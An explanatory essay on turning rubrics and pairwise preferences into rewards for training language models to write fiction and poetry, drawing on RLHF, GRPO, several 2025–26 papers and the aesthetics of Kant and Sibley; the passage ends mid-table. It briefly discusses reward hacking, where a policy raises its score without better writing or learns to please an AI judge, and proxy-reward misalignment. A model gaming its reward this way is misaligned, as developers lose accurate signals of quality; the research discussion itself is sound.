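# Rubrics and pairwise preferences as training signals for creative writing

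## How rubrics and pairwise choices become rewards

Rubrics and pairwise preferences are two kinds of feedback developers use to train language models to write stories, poems and other creative texts. A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, that a judge uses to score a text. A pairwise preference is a judgement that one of two texts answering the same prompt is better. Training requires a single number for each text, called the reward, so both kinds of feedback have to be converted into rewards before a model can learn from them.

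Using rubrics or pairwise preferences involves two separate decisions, whether to write down the criteria and whether the judge looks at texts one at a time or side by side. Researchers often merge these decisions by treating rubrics and pairwise preferences as alternatives. A method can list criteria and still compare texts in pairs, or it can learn from pairs and then score each text alone, as the best-known method does.

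### Why a story has no answer key

In pretraining, a language model learns from an enormous collection of documents to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It writes by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. At this stage it can continue a story, but it has no special tendency to continue it well, because the collection includes bad stories as well as good ones. Developers usually then fine-tune the model on demonstrations, which are sample answers for it to imitate. Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Writing-RL* that what a model can learn this way is limited by the ability of the humans or models that write the demonstrations.

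Reinforcement learning doesn't use a sample answer. The model being trained, called the policy, writes a complete draft for a prompt, and some procedure gives that draft a reward. An update then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens of a well-rewarded draft more probable and those of a badly rewarded draft less probable. The cycle repeats with new prompts, often for hundreds or thousands of steps. Because the model isn't shown better drafts, it has to produce them by chance, and they have to receive higher rewards for it to improve.

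In mathematics the reward is easy to compute because a program can compare the final answer with the known one. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe the simplest rule, which gives 1 if the two are equivalent and −1 otherwise. For code, the program runs a set of tests. Jia and colleagues quote a Chinese saying that the literary arts have no absolute first place. They place tasks on a spectrum, with mathematics and code at one end, questions with looser answers in the middle, and creative writing at the other end, where there is no reference answer.

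A program can still check parts of a creative task, such as the number of lines in a sonnet or words in a story. But a dull sonnet of fourteen lines would pass as readily as a good one, so these checks measure very little of what readers care about.

According to Wolfe's overview of the field, *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, rule-based checks are harder for a model to exploit than a learned reward, which makes long training runs safer. A story, however, needs a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the quality people want. This creates a risk of reward hacking, in which the policy raises its reward without improving the writing.

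### From a rubric to a number

Rubrics come from education, where teachers use them to make marking consistent. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) adopts that field's distinction between "analytic" and "atomic" rubrics. An analytic rubric scores several dimensions of quality separately, each on a scale. An atomic rubric breaks quality into yes/no propositions, so the judge decides whether a text does something, not how much. Chen and colleagues regard holistic judgement, a verdict on overall quality without listed criteria, as a forerunner of the rubric.

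Suppose the prompt asks for a story of under 500 words about two sisters dividing their late mother's furniture. A rubric of the yes/no kind might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict on one draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The sisters want different things from the day | 3 | Yes |
| 2. The ending changes the meaning of an earlier moment | 3 | Yes |
| 3. A reader could tell the sisters apart by their speech alone | 2 | No |
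| 4. The story stays under 500 words | 2 | Yes |

An AI judge, which is a language model prompted or trained to grade or compare texts, reads the draft and returns the verdicts. The reward is the weighted fraction of criteria met. With *w* for a criterion's weight and *v* for its verdict (1 for yes, 0 for no):

reward = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

The draft above earns 3 + 3 + 0 + 2 = 8 points out of 10, a reward of 0.8. Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards between 0 and 1, so a prompt with five criteria and one with fifteen have the same reward scale.

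The formula and the method's name come from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025). *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) traces the older idea of steering training with written principles to Constitutional AI in 2022, which had a model apply a fixed list of principles to its own answers, and to Rule Based Rewards in 2024, which turned written safety rules directly into rewards. Gunjal and colleagues gave each prompt its own rubric. A strong language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria per prompt and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the researchers assigned these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the responses. Gunjal and colleagues also note that a checkable mathematics problem is the special case of a rubric with one criterion, "the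 answer is correct".

A rubric can also score faults. Gunjal and colleagues phrase a pitfall positively ("the response avoids misinformation"), so a response earns credit for avoiding it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives the general version, in which a criterion can have a negative weight and a draft earns the absolute value of that weight by avoiding the fault. If the furniture rubric also included "the narrator explains the moral", weighted −2, the same draft would score 10/12 (0.83) if it left the moral out and 8/12 (0.67) if it spelled it out.

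The judge can also combine the criteria itself, which Gunjal and colleagues call implicit aggregation. It sees all the criteria with their labels and gives the draft one rating from 1 to 10. This did best overall in their experiments, ahead of the explicit sum, whose hand-set weights they found brittle. However, a developer can no longer see which criterion lowered a draft's score.

None of those experiments involved fiction. Gunjal and colleagues trained on medicine and science, and compared the rubric with a plain 1–10 rating from the same judge (Direct-Likert). The best rubric variant beat this baseline by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, which consists of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, which consists of hard multiple-choice science questions.

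It is unclear how much of this carries over to stories, because the model that wrote the rubrics normally had a reference answer, and a request for a story about two sisters comes with none. In the paper's HealthBench comparison, training with these rubrics scored 35.9%, close to the 34.8% from human-written rubrics, but training with rubrics written without the reference answer scored 32.0%. Even these weaker rubrics helped a good deal, since the plain rating scored 23.9%. A single generic rubric for every prompt also did poorly because it missed each prompt's specific requirements.

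### From choices to a number

The standard method for turning pairwise preferences into rewards is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It took its familiar form in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the work behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models. First, people write demonstrations and the model learns to imitate them. Next, people compare the model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The prompts included fiction from the start; one illustrative example is a request for a short story in which a bear befriends a seal at the beach.

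About 40 contractors compared the outputs. To save time, each ranked four to nine outputs at once, which produced between six and 36 pairs per ranking. They didn't have to explain their choices. Wolfe considers this a loss of control, because the contractors' standards are only implicit in thousands of combined choices, so a developer can't edit one directly. For creative writing, it could equally be an advantage, because a reader may know which of two poems is better without being able to say why.

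Turning choices into numbers requires an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each text has a hidden score and that the gap between two scores fixes how often people prefer one text to the other. If drafts A and B have the rewards *a* and *b*, then:

probability that A is preferred = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

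If two drafts have equal rewards, the predicted chance that a person will prefer either one is 50%. A gap of 1 predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring draft 73% of the time, a gap of 2 predicts 88%, and larger gaps bring the prediction gradually closer to 100%. Fitting adjusts the reward model's parameters so that these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the person's actual choice. A reward gap of 1 gives a penalty of about 0.31 if it is in the right direction and 1.31 if it is in the wrong direction, so confident mistakes have the most influence on the fit.

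The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding 5 to every reward would leave its predictions unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set the zero point by convention, and they chose the average score of the human demonstrations. A Bradley–Terry reward of 0.8 has no meaning on its own, whereas a rubric score of 0.8 means that a draft met criteria carrying four fifths of the total weight.

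Agreement among the people choosing limits how well a reward model can fit their choices. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, on a mix of tasks that were only partly stories. Reward models trained on the choices of some contractors predicted that same group's choices with 72% accuracy and the remaining contractors' choices with 70%.

During reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy drifts from the model it started as, because the reward model's scores become unreliable for texts unlike those it was trained on. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) add in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty also preserves variety by keeping the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Their method, DPO, trains the policy directly on stored pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability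 of the chosen draft and lowers that of the rejected one, and it adjusts most for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order.

### Learning from a group of drafts

A reward of 0.8 should make the policy write more like that draft if its drafts for the prompt usually score 0.5, but less like it if they usually score 0.95. PPO, the algorithm that Ouyang and colleagues used, estimates the expected score with an additional model, typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which takes less computation because it doesn't need this additional model. Instead, the policy writes several drafts for the same prompt, and their average reward serves as the expected score. Much of the later work on creative writing uses GRPO or a variant.

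If four drafts of the furniture story receive rubric rewards of 0.8, 0.8, 1.0 and 0.6, the average is 0.8. Subtracting that average from each reward gives the advantages that drive the update, which are 0, 0, +0.2 and −0.2. The policy becomes more likely to write as it did in the third draft and less likely to write as it did in the fourth. The first two drafts contribute nothing to the update, even if one failed on the sisters' speech and the other on length, because the two criteria have the same weight and the reward includes only the sum of the judge's verdicts.

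Every token in a draft receives the same advantage. A good sentence in the fourth draft therefore becomes less probable along with the rest of that draft, while a weak sentence in the third becomes more probable. These errors should largely average out over many drafts, but this is an imprecise way to teach prose, and equally so whether the reward comes from a rubric or a preference.

The original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. For the four drafts, this is about 0.14, so the advantages become 0, 0, +1.41 and −1.41. A group with rewards of 0.80, 0.80, 0.81 and 0.79 would have the same advantages. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the division gives extra influence to prompts whose drafts score almost alike. That may be tolerable when a program checks the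 answers, but when an AI judge scores fiction, a difference of 0.01 could easily be noise. Some later methods therefore only subtract the average.

When all four drafts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Once nearly all drafts get the same high score, which is called saturation, the reward can no longer guide training, even though a human reader might still see room for improvement.

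### Two decisions, four combinations

GRPO compares rewards, but the judge behind those rewards may never have seen two drafts together. In the furniture example it read each story alone, and the comparison was arithmetic done afterwards. That is absolute scoring: giving a text a score without comparing it with another text. In relative scoring, a text's score depends on how it fares in comparisons with other texts. (Much of the technical literature calls these "pointwise" and "pairwise"; *MatrixReward* (2026), for instance, sorts rival methods under those names.)

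*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) combines relative scoring with a rubric. A judge reads two drafts for the same prompt and decides which is better on one criterion, such as whether the plot is clear. A draft's reward for that criterion is its win rate, the share of comparisons it wins. In a group of eight drafts, one that beats five of the other seven gets 5/7, or about 0.71. The method repeats this for each criterion in use and takes a weighted average of the rewards.

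Crossing the two decisions gives four combinations, each with a real method in it:

| | Absolute scoring | Relative scoring |
|---|---|---|
| **Criteria listed** | Rubrics as Rewards (Gunjal and colleagues): weighted fraction of criteria met | Rubric Curriculum RL (Motwani and colleagues): win rate against sibling drafts on each criterion |
| **Holistic judgement** | Direct-Likert, the baseline of Gunjal and colleagues: one rating from 1 to 10, no rubric | DPO (Rafailov and colleagues): recorded choices of the better of two drafts |

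The usual debate about rubrics and preferences compares the top left cell with the bottom right one. A difference between those two could come from the criteria, the use of comparisons, or both. Separating these causes requires comparing cells within the same row or column. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) provides some of the baselines needed for this, using GRPO with rewards based on one overall score per draft, scores built up from a rubric, and a win rate over all pairs.

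An RLHF reward model is trained on pairwise preferences but scores one draft at a time. During reinforcement learning it belongs in the bottom left cell with the plain 1–10 rating, although people tend to classify it as a comparison method because of its training data. A finding that "pairwise" training works better or worse may therefore concern how researchers collected the data or how they computed the reward during training, and a method can use comparisons in one of these steps without using them in the other.

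Under absolute scoring, all the drafts in a group can score well or badly. Under relative scoring within a group, the average win rate is always one half, provided that every comparison has a winner. Four drafts in a clear order of merit get 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 whether they are all superb or all dreadful. This reward does not saturate as a rubric score can, but it also doesn't show whether the group as a whole has improved.

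Some methods get around this by comparing drafts with an outside text. Lei and colleagues have the judge compare each draft with a stored reference text, and the draft earns a reward of 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Once the policy has beaten the current reference for a prompt, they switch to a stronger one.

A method can also share features of more than one row. The judge in *Writing-Zero* receives some general principles of writing, writes more specific criteria for the two drafts it is comparing, and then scores the pair. It uses explicit criteria, but no one fixed the full list in advance, and the list may change from one pair to the next.

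### Who does the judging

The table does not specify who the judge is. A person or a model can score a story against a rubric or choose between two poems, so in principle each of the four cells has a human version and an AI version.

Training requires more verdicts than any team of readers could give while a model trains. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 drafts per prompt, so checking 7 to 20 criteria one by one takes between 112 and 320 verdicts for a single prompt. Eight drafts form 28 pairs, so comparing each pair on all 13 criteria from the Motwani experiments takes 364 comparisons per prompt. Human judgement therefore mostly enters beforehand, through the rubric or the choices that a reward model learns from, and a model gives the verdicts at every training step.

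Whichever cell a method belongs to, how well its judge stands in for human readers is a separate question. Lei and colleagues report an agreement of 0.75 between their AI judge and human judges. Knowing that such judges tend to favour whichever text comes first, they always put the policy's draft second, which halves the number of comparisons and makes it harder for the policy to win. Motwani and colleagues rely least on people. Their judge is a frozen copy of the model they are training, and the reward uses no human preference data. Human taste still enters directly mainly through the hand-written list of criteria.

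## Why a rubric for a poem is hard to write and apply

In *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work* (2025), an episode of the podcast Conversations with Tyler, the economist Tyler Cowen asks why anyone would pay a poet $150 an hour. Foody's company, Mercor, which recruits experts to help AI developers train and test their models, had advertised that rate. Foody answers that a poet teaches a model something once and the model then applies it for billions of users. The poet might write a rubric, much as an English professor does for marking essays.

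Cowen then asks what poetry data Foody would want if he could have anything for free, such as a tape of a class discussing poems. Foody asks for a rubric. He divides training data into examples of good output, which a model can read and learn from, and measures of success, which let it attempt a task many times and learn from the scores. He considers the measures more valuable. A rubric for a poem would reward it for evoking a particular idea or having a certain style, and penalise it for saying certain things.

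Foody admits that a rubric for poetry is hard to write accurately and hard to apply because poetry is "very unbounded", whereas an essay assignment is usually narrow enough for one rubric to fit every student's essay. Cowen objects that taste, for Kant, is essentially whatever a rubric can't capture, so a company that needs taste and asks for a rubric may be hoping to get taste without the work it takes. Foody replies that people with taste could instead choose between pairs of responses, as in RLHF, until the model learns their preferences.

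Choosing between poems spares the poet from stating any criteria, but it doesn't settle which people should choose. Foody is openly undecided about that. He would look more for writers whose work appeals to readers than for poets who have spent a long time in school. He wants the poets who grade to agree to some extent, but not so much that unusual cases disappear. When Cowen brings up studies in which readers prefer AI poems that people with "taste" think are worse, Foody says it depends on what the developer is optimising for. Cowen distrusts most contemporary poets and wonders whether models should learn from the periods when an art was at its peak. Foody guesses that models will eventually learn the taste of every era and adapt to each user.

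Personal taste affects rubrics about as much as it affects pairwise preferences. A poet who loves Milton would favor the same qualities in a rubric as in a thousand choices between drafts.

### What Kant ruled out

Cowen's summary leaves out a distinction that matters for training, which Kant draws in *The Critique of Judgement* between the agreeable and the beautiful. Someone who finds a wine agreeable claims only that it pleases them, whereas someone who calls a poem beautiful expects everyone else to agree, as if beauty were a property of the poem, but can't prove it. Kant concludes that no rule can compel anyone to recognise a thing as beautiful. If he disliked a poem and was told that it obeyed all the rules of the most famous critics, he would sooner suppose that the rules were wrong, or didn't apply, than change his mind. Likewise, he can't work out whether he will enjoy a dish from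 knowing that he enjoys its ingredients.

Kant is just as firm that a hundred people praising a poem can't prove its beauty to someone who dislikes it, though they may make that person doubt their own experience. A reward model fitted to thousands of choices aggregates the same kind of judgment, so his reasons count against treating either pairwise preferences or rubrics as proof of beauty.

But a reward isn't meant to prove that a poem is good. Kant accepts that people agree enough about what is agreeable for a good host to learn how to please all the guests. The host's rules are "general only, not universal", but such rules would be enough for a company trying to predict what its users will enjoy. Most of what Foody describes concerns the agreeable in Kant's sense. The objection is stronger against a developer who wants the model to write good poems whether or not users like them.

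Kant also says that because concepts and precepts can't determine taste, it needs examples more than any other faculty does, especially works that people have long admired. Neither rubrics nor preference data directly supply such works, since a rubric gives precepts and preference data usually compares drafts that a model has just produced. A model gets such poems from pretraining or demonstrations.

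### Features that don't add up

The philosopher Frank Sibley's *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959) bears more directly on how to write a criterion. It distinguishes remarks that anyone with normal eyes, ears and intelligence can check, such as that a novel has many characters, from remarks that take sensitivity to make, such as that a poem is tightly knit or deeply moving. Aesthetic qualities like these depend on checkable features. A poem is moving because of its particular words in their particular order. But Sibley argues that no list of checkable features is enough to guarantee an aesthetic quality.

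He contrasts this with intelligence. Being good at chess isn't necessary for intelligence, but it can only count in favour of it, and nobody could deny that a person with enough such abilities is intelligent. Features don't add up to delicacy in this way. Pale colours and gentle curves tend to go with delicacy, but a vase that has them may be insipid. Other features, such as regular metre and rhyme, have no fixed tendency and can make one poem powerful and another monotonous.

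Rubrics that add up weighted verdicts handle the metre example poorly. If "keeps a regular metre" has a weight of 2, a poem with a regular metre gets two points whether the metre strengthens or deadens it. Writing a new rubric for each prompt helps somewhat, since a lullaby and an elegy can then have different criteria. But two lullabies for the same prompt may also need different things, and Sibley's argument applies to individual works. He points out that the same colour that makes one picture delicate can spoil another. A judge that sees all the criteria and gives one overall rating, as in one variant from Gunjal and colleagues, is less prone to this problem because it can consider how the features work together.

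Sibley makes an exception for features that rule a quality out. A painting made up entirely of pale pastels can't be garish. By the same reasoning, a poem made up entirely of stock phrases can hardly be fresh, so a rubric should be more reliable when it penalises faults than when it rewards merits. But this holds only when the feature runs through the whole work. A painting can still be garish when much of its colour is pale, and a good poem may use a cliché on purpose.

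His argument also doesn't cover criteria that already contain an aesthetic term. "The imagery is vivid" comes much closer to what a reader cares about than "there are at least three images", but the judge then has to decide whether the imagery is vivid. Foody finds poetry rubrics hard both to write and to apply because the criteria that are easy to apply miss most of what makes a poem good, and those that come closer need a judge with taste.

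### Beardsley's general standards

Monroe Beardsley, an American philosopher of the same period, thought that general principles govern evaluation and that a critic can justify a verdict by inferring it from them, according to Avci's *On the Defensibility of Aesthetic Judgments*. *Relevance and Generality in Aesthetic Evaluation* traces these principles to his view that a work is valuable for its capacity to cause aesthetic experience, and that the features that cause it are unity, complexity and intensity.

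According to Peters, one premise of such an argument is that a work has certain qualities, and another is that these qualities make works good or at least contribute to their value. In a rubric, the judge's verdict on a criterion serves as the first premise and the criterion's weight serves as the second.

Beardsley and Sibley disagree less than they seem to. Beardsley's principles lead from aesthetic qualities to a verdict of merit, while Sibley's argument is about the earlier step from checkable features to aesthetic qualities. Unity, for example, could always count in a poem's favour even if no checklist can establish whether a poem has it, and "unified" is the first of Sibley's examples of terms that require taste. Sibley says in a footnote that he would also reject general criteria for merit, but he treats that as a separate question and doesn't argue for it.

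A rubric based on Beardsley's principles would have three criteria and leave the judge to decide nearly everything else. Those three are open to dispute, and *Relevance and Generality in Aesthetic Evaluation* argues that other features also cause aesthetic experience. Such lists also become dated. *The Myth of the Aesthetic* cites the philosopher Berys Gaut's observation that a modern list would have to include qualities such as being transgressive and resisting closure. Sibley's examples favour elegance and delicacy, which mid-twentieth-century critics valued. A poet who writes a rubric for Mercor also chooses which qualities to favour, but others can see and change that choice because it is written down.

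### Defining, predicting and teaching

The claim that a rubric can't capture taste could mean that criteria can't define quality, can't predict it, or can't help anyone learn to produce it. Kant and Sibley make a good case for the first. But a reward can work for training without defining a good poem, as long as better poems usually get higher rewards.

Whether criteria can predict quality is an empirical question, and Sibley concedes more on it than his conclusion suggests. He imagines a man with no aesthetic sensitivity who works out rules for which objects other people call delicate. With careful observation and intelligent guessing, this man "might frequently say the right things". Sibley objects that the man has guessed at the delicacy rather than seen it, and that a slight change in an object could ruin his calculations at any time.

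An AI judge with a rubric may be in a similar position. For training, how often its verdicts are right matters more than whether it can really detect delicacy. The slight changes are a bigger worry here than in a gallery, because training keeps moving the policy's drafts in whatever direction raises the reward. A rule that works well for the poems a model writes today may work less well once training has shaped the poems to satisfy it.

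Sibley holds that critics can help people notice an aesthetic quality they have missed. Critics point to ordinary features, name the quality, offer metaphors and comparisons, ask how a picture would look with one colour changed, and repeat themselves. For example, a remark about where a line breaks can help a reader hear a poem's hesitancy, even though line breaks of that kind don't guarantee hesitancy.

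A remark about a poem works because the listener goes back to the poem with the remark in mind. In the usual kind of reinforcement learning, the policy receives only the combined score, not the remark. A criterion that would help a student as a comment may therefore teach a model much less as part of a score.

### Eight poems about butterflies

*MatrixReward* contains a worked example that shows what happens when an AI judge applies a rubric to poems. The prompt asks for a poem about a girl who doesn't give the speaker butterflies, because butterflies leave after a while and the speaker's feelings for her are here to stay. The rubric has four criteria:

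1. The answer is an original poem, and not prose, advice, explanation, unsolicited criticism or moralising (3 points).
2. It clearly expresses the contrast between butterflies that leave and feelings that stay (3 points).
3. Its imagery, metaphor, rhythm or rhyme makes the sentiment lyrical and not generic or awkward (2 points).
4. It keeps a sincere, affectionate, first-person romantic tone (2 points).

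The policy wrote eight poems. An AI judge compared every pair on each criterion, 112 comparisons in all. A tie counted as half a win for each poem. The table gives each poem's win rate on each criterion and the resulting reward for quality.

| Poem | 1. Original poem | 2. Contrast | 3. Craft | 4. Tone | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.286 | 0.643 | 0.143 | 0.357 | 0.421 |
| 2 | 0.286 | 0.143 | 0.214 | 0.071 | 0.113 |
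| 3 | 0.286 | 0.000 | 0.286 | 0.071 | 0.074 |
| 4 | 0.357 | 0.500 | 0.643 | 0.786 | 0.531 |
| 5 | 0.893 | 0.643 | 0.929 | 0.786 | 0.840 |
| 6 | 0.643 | 0.857 | 0.429 | 0.714 | 0.701 |
| 7 | 0.429 | 0.357 | 0.429 | 0.357 | 0.361 |
| 8 | 0.821 | 0.857 | 0.929 | 0.857 | 0.946 |

The reward isn't a simple average. After rescaling and weighting the win rates, the method constructs two imaginary poems, one with the group's best value on every criterion and one with its worst. It then measures how far each real poem is from both:

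reward = distance from worst / (distance from best + distance from worst)

For poem 8 this is 0.2316 / (0.0133 + 0.2316), or 0.946. All eight poems also get one point for having a valid format, so that point makes no difference. An ordinary weighted average of the win rates would also put poem 8 at the top, with 0.86, and poem 3 at the bottom, with 0.16.

Those two poems start almost identically. Poem 3 begins "She doesn't give me butterflies, / Not the flutter, not the flight," and poem 8 begins "She doesn't give me butterflies— / no flutter, no frantic flight." A list of checkable features would hardly distinguish these lines. Sibley had this sort of case in mind, but it isn't strong evidence for his argument, because the difference in reward could come from the rest of the poems. *MatrixReward* prints only the opening lines, so readers can't compare the judge's verdicts with their own.

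All eight answers are poems, so they all meet the first criterion. If the judge were checking only for that, every comparison would be a tie and every win rate would be 0.5, but the win rates range from 0.286 to 0.893.

The criterion's wording may be part of the explanation. It also requires originality and rules out explaining and moralising, so a poem that spells out its message could fairly lose on those grounds. The instructions may have contributed too, because asking the judge which response is better on the criterion encourages it to look for differences of degree in something closer to a yes/no matter.

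The judge's overall preference for a poem may also have influenced its verdict on each criterion, even though its instructions were to consider only that criterion. Psychologists call this a halo effect. Across the eight poems, win rates on the first criterion correlate with those for craft (0.86), tone (0.77) and the contrast (0.70). A halo effect would produce this pattern, but so would a real tendency for better-crafted poems to moralise less, and eight poems for one prompt aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations. A more direct test would be to add a moralising couplet to a poem and see whether only its win rate on the first criterion falls.

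This criterion probably exists because of how the rubric was written. In *MatrixReward*, a language model writes the criteria after reading the prompt and four existing answers ranked by quality, and it is instructed to look for differences among the answers. The criterion excludes prose, advice and unsolicited criticism, which suggests that at least one of the four answers wasn't a poem. If so, the criterion was useful for telling those answers apart but of little use once the policy produced only poems.

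Absolute scoring with yes/no verdicts might then have given all eight drafts full marks on the first criterion, in which case that criterion would have contributed nothing to the update. Relative scoring did produce differences, but it is unclear what they measure. The method tries to correct for overlap by reducing the weight of criteria whose win rates closely follow those of the others. That calculation alone would have cut the first criterion's share of the weight from 0.30 to 0.24, but the method then blends the result with the original weights, which brings the share back up to 0.29.

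The criterion did little damage in this group. Without it, a weighted average of the other three would still put poem 8 first and poem 3 last. But a developer who sees rising win rates on the first criterion might conclude that the model is learning to avoid moralising, when it could be learning some other way to score well with the judge.

### What a program can check and what needs a judge

*MatrixReward* doesn't compare its judge's verdicts on these poems with anyone else's. Li, Wang and Wilkinson (2026) make that comparison for a larger set of poems in *POEMetric*. They collected 203 human poems in seven fixed forms, including sonnets, ballads and villanelles, and had 30 language models write a total of 6,090 poems with the same forms and themes. They evaluated the AI poems on ten measures.

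A program can estimate three of the ten criteria. It checks form by looking up each word's stresses and sounds in a pronouncing dictionary and comparing them with the required metre and rhyme scheme. It measures variety of vocabulary as the ratio of different words to total words over a moving window. It estimates creativity by how few words a model's poem shares with the human poem on which the prompt was based. The creativity measure is a very weak proxy, since a poem of random words would score well.

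The other seven criteria need a judge, who rates how much they agree with a statement from 1 to 5. These criteria are theme, idiosyncrasy, emotional resonance, imagery, literary devices, overall quality ("This is a good poem") and whether a human wrote the poem. Judges also rate form, vocabulary and creativity, which have scores that don't need a judge as well.

Even form is harder to judge than it sounds. Li and colleagues began with 1,309 human poems from two large poetry websites and kept only the 203 that a program matched to a recognised pattern. They required only a 70% match on metre and rhyme, because a stricter threshold would have rejected poems for small stylistic variations. The program may have rejected some poems by mistake, but a rubric that rewarded strict form would evidently penalise many published poems.

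The program and the AI judge can also give different results for something countable. The program measured a more varied vocabulary in the models' poems than in the human poems. The AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the human poems an average of 3.82 for varied vocabulary, higher than its averages for six of the seven models the paper examines most closely. A reader may reasonably mean more by "varied" than a ratio of words. But the result would also fit a halo effect, since the same judge rated the human poems much higher overall.

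To check the AI judge, Li and colleagues asked seven experts, including professional poets and literature professors, to rate 58 of the poems. Gemini gave the same rating as the experts 66% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-4o and 44% for DeepSeek-R1. Exact matches on a five-point scale can easily happen by chance, especially on a measure such as theme, where most poems score highly. Gemini's weighted kappa, which allows for chance and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, was 0.36, and its rank correlation was 0.38. Perfect agreement would give 1 on both.

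Li and colleagues call this strong agreement, but "modest" seems more accurate. They point out that human reviewers of research papers have a correlation of only 0.41 with one another, so it may be unrealistic to expect much more. Agreement between experts rating the same poems would be a more useful comparison, but they don't give a figure for it.

The judges also differed in how widely they spread their ratings of overall quality:

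| Judge | Average rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 2.43 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.00 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 3.69 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.26 | 0.20 |

DeepSeek-R1 gave almost every poem a high rating. Used for rewards, its ratings would barely separate drafts that experts considered poor from those they considered good. The original GRPO would then magnify any noise in its ratings.

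Gemini gave the human poems an average of 4.22 for overall quality and the best model's poems 3.20. It recognised 80 of the 203 human poems, either by quoting the original or by identifying the poet's style, so fame may have raised their scores. Fame can't explain the whole gap, because the experts recognised only one of the 13 human poems they read and still preferred the human work, with an average of 3.46 against 2.40 for the best model. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current models.

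These results suggest that criteria can predict quality to some extent, since a good AI judge with a list of statements does better than chance at matching expert readers. But it is wrong too often for its verdict on any one poem to deserve much confidence. The choice of judge also matters as much as the wording of the criteria.

### Teaching by conversation

Tohar, Hayat and Leshem (2026), in *Creating a digital poet*, tried to teach a model poetry without turning their judgements into a reward. Their Hebrew workshop for GPT-4 ran for 14 sessions of about two hours each over seven months. Each session introduced one principle. The model wrote poems that applied it, the researchers criticised them in detail, and the model revised them. It then put the principle into its own words for use in later sessions. Early sessions covered avoiding clichés, widening vocabulary and controlling punctuation,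 and later ones covered original metaphors, biblical allusion and current events.

The researchers didn't train the model's weights. Whatever the model learned from the workshop was in the accumulated drafts, criticism and summaries, which it could read as it wrote.

The principles resemble the criteria of a rubric, and "avoid clichés" could appear in either. But in the workshop the model received the criterion in words, along with comments on a particular draft, much as Sibley's critic points to a particular line. With a rubric reward, it would have received only a score for the draft, such as 0.6.

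By the end, the model had adopted the pen name Naomi Efron and produced 50 poems, which a commercial publisher released as a book after light editing. Tohar and colleagues then gave 50 humanities students and graduates six poems each, three by the model and three by established Israeli poets. The participants labelled 54% of the human poems and 52% of the model's poems as human, so they did about as well as if they had guessed.

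This is weaker evidence for the workshop than it may appear. Participants judged who wrote the poems, not how good they were, and the researchers selected 18 of the model's poems for the test to avoid near-duplicates and cover more topics. The test also didn't include poems that GPT-4 had written before the workshop, so nobody can tell how much of the result came from seven months of criticism and how much came from what the model could already do.

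The workshop failed most clearly at rhyme and metre. The model wrote coherent free verse but couldn't sustain the classical Hebrew forms, however the researchers taught them. Tohar and colleagues suggest that a model that predicts one word at a time has difficulty planning ahead for rhyme. Rhyme and metre are also the parts a program can check most easily, so they would be natural candidates for a reward, while metaphor and allusion seem better suited to criticism in words.

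Tohar and colleagues acknowledge that their own preferences and cultural priorities may have shaped the workshop's poems, so the question of whose taste a model should learn remains. They recommend repeating the experiment with more diverse teachers and other curricula.

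## What theory predicts each signal can teach

Researchers who study training rewards mathematically often work out what a model would learn if training went perfectly, with unlimited data and computing power. Hardly any of this work concerns poems or stories, but it can reveal problems caused by the kind of feedback itself, which a developer couldn't fix by hiring more readers or training for longer.

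### When a rubric leaves something out

No rubric can list everything readers value in a story. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes when such omissions cause harm. In its model, a person values several attributes and always wants more of each, but a shared limit keeps them from all increasing indefinitely. The person gives a machine a proxy reward that depends on only some of these attributes and increases with each of those. The machine then maximizes this reward within the limit.

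If the process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the machine could lower an omitted attribute a little, use the freed resources to raise a listed one, and get a higher reward, so the process wouldn't have settled.

That could still leave the person better off if the listed attributes improve enough. A second theorem gives conditions under which it leaves them worse off, with their situation eventually falling below any given level. The main condition is diminishing returns, meaning that each further gain in a listed attribute benefits the person less relative to what it uses up. The theorem also requires that an omitted attribute can fall far enough to do that much damage.

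Suppose a rubric for 500-word stories rewards coherence and imagery but omits surprise. The three compete for space, and readers value their sum. In the numbers below, the squares of the attribute scores can't add up to more than 100. This limit comes from the paper's example about ranking posts for users.

| Stage of training | Coherence | Imagery | Surprise | Rubric score | Value to readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
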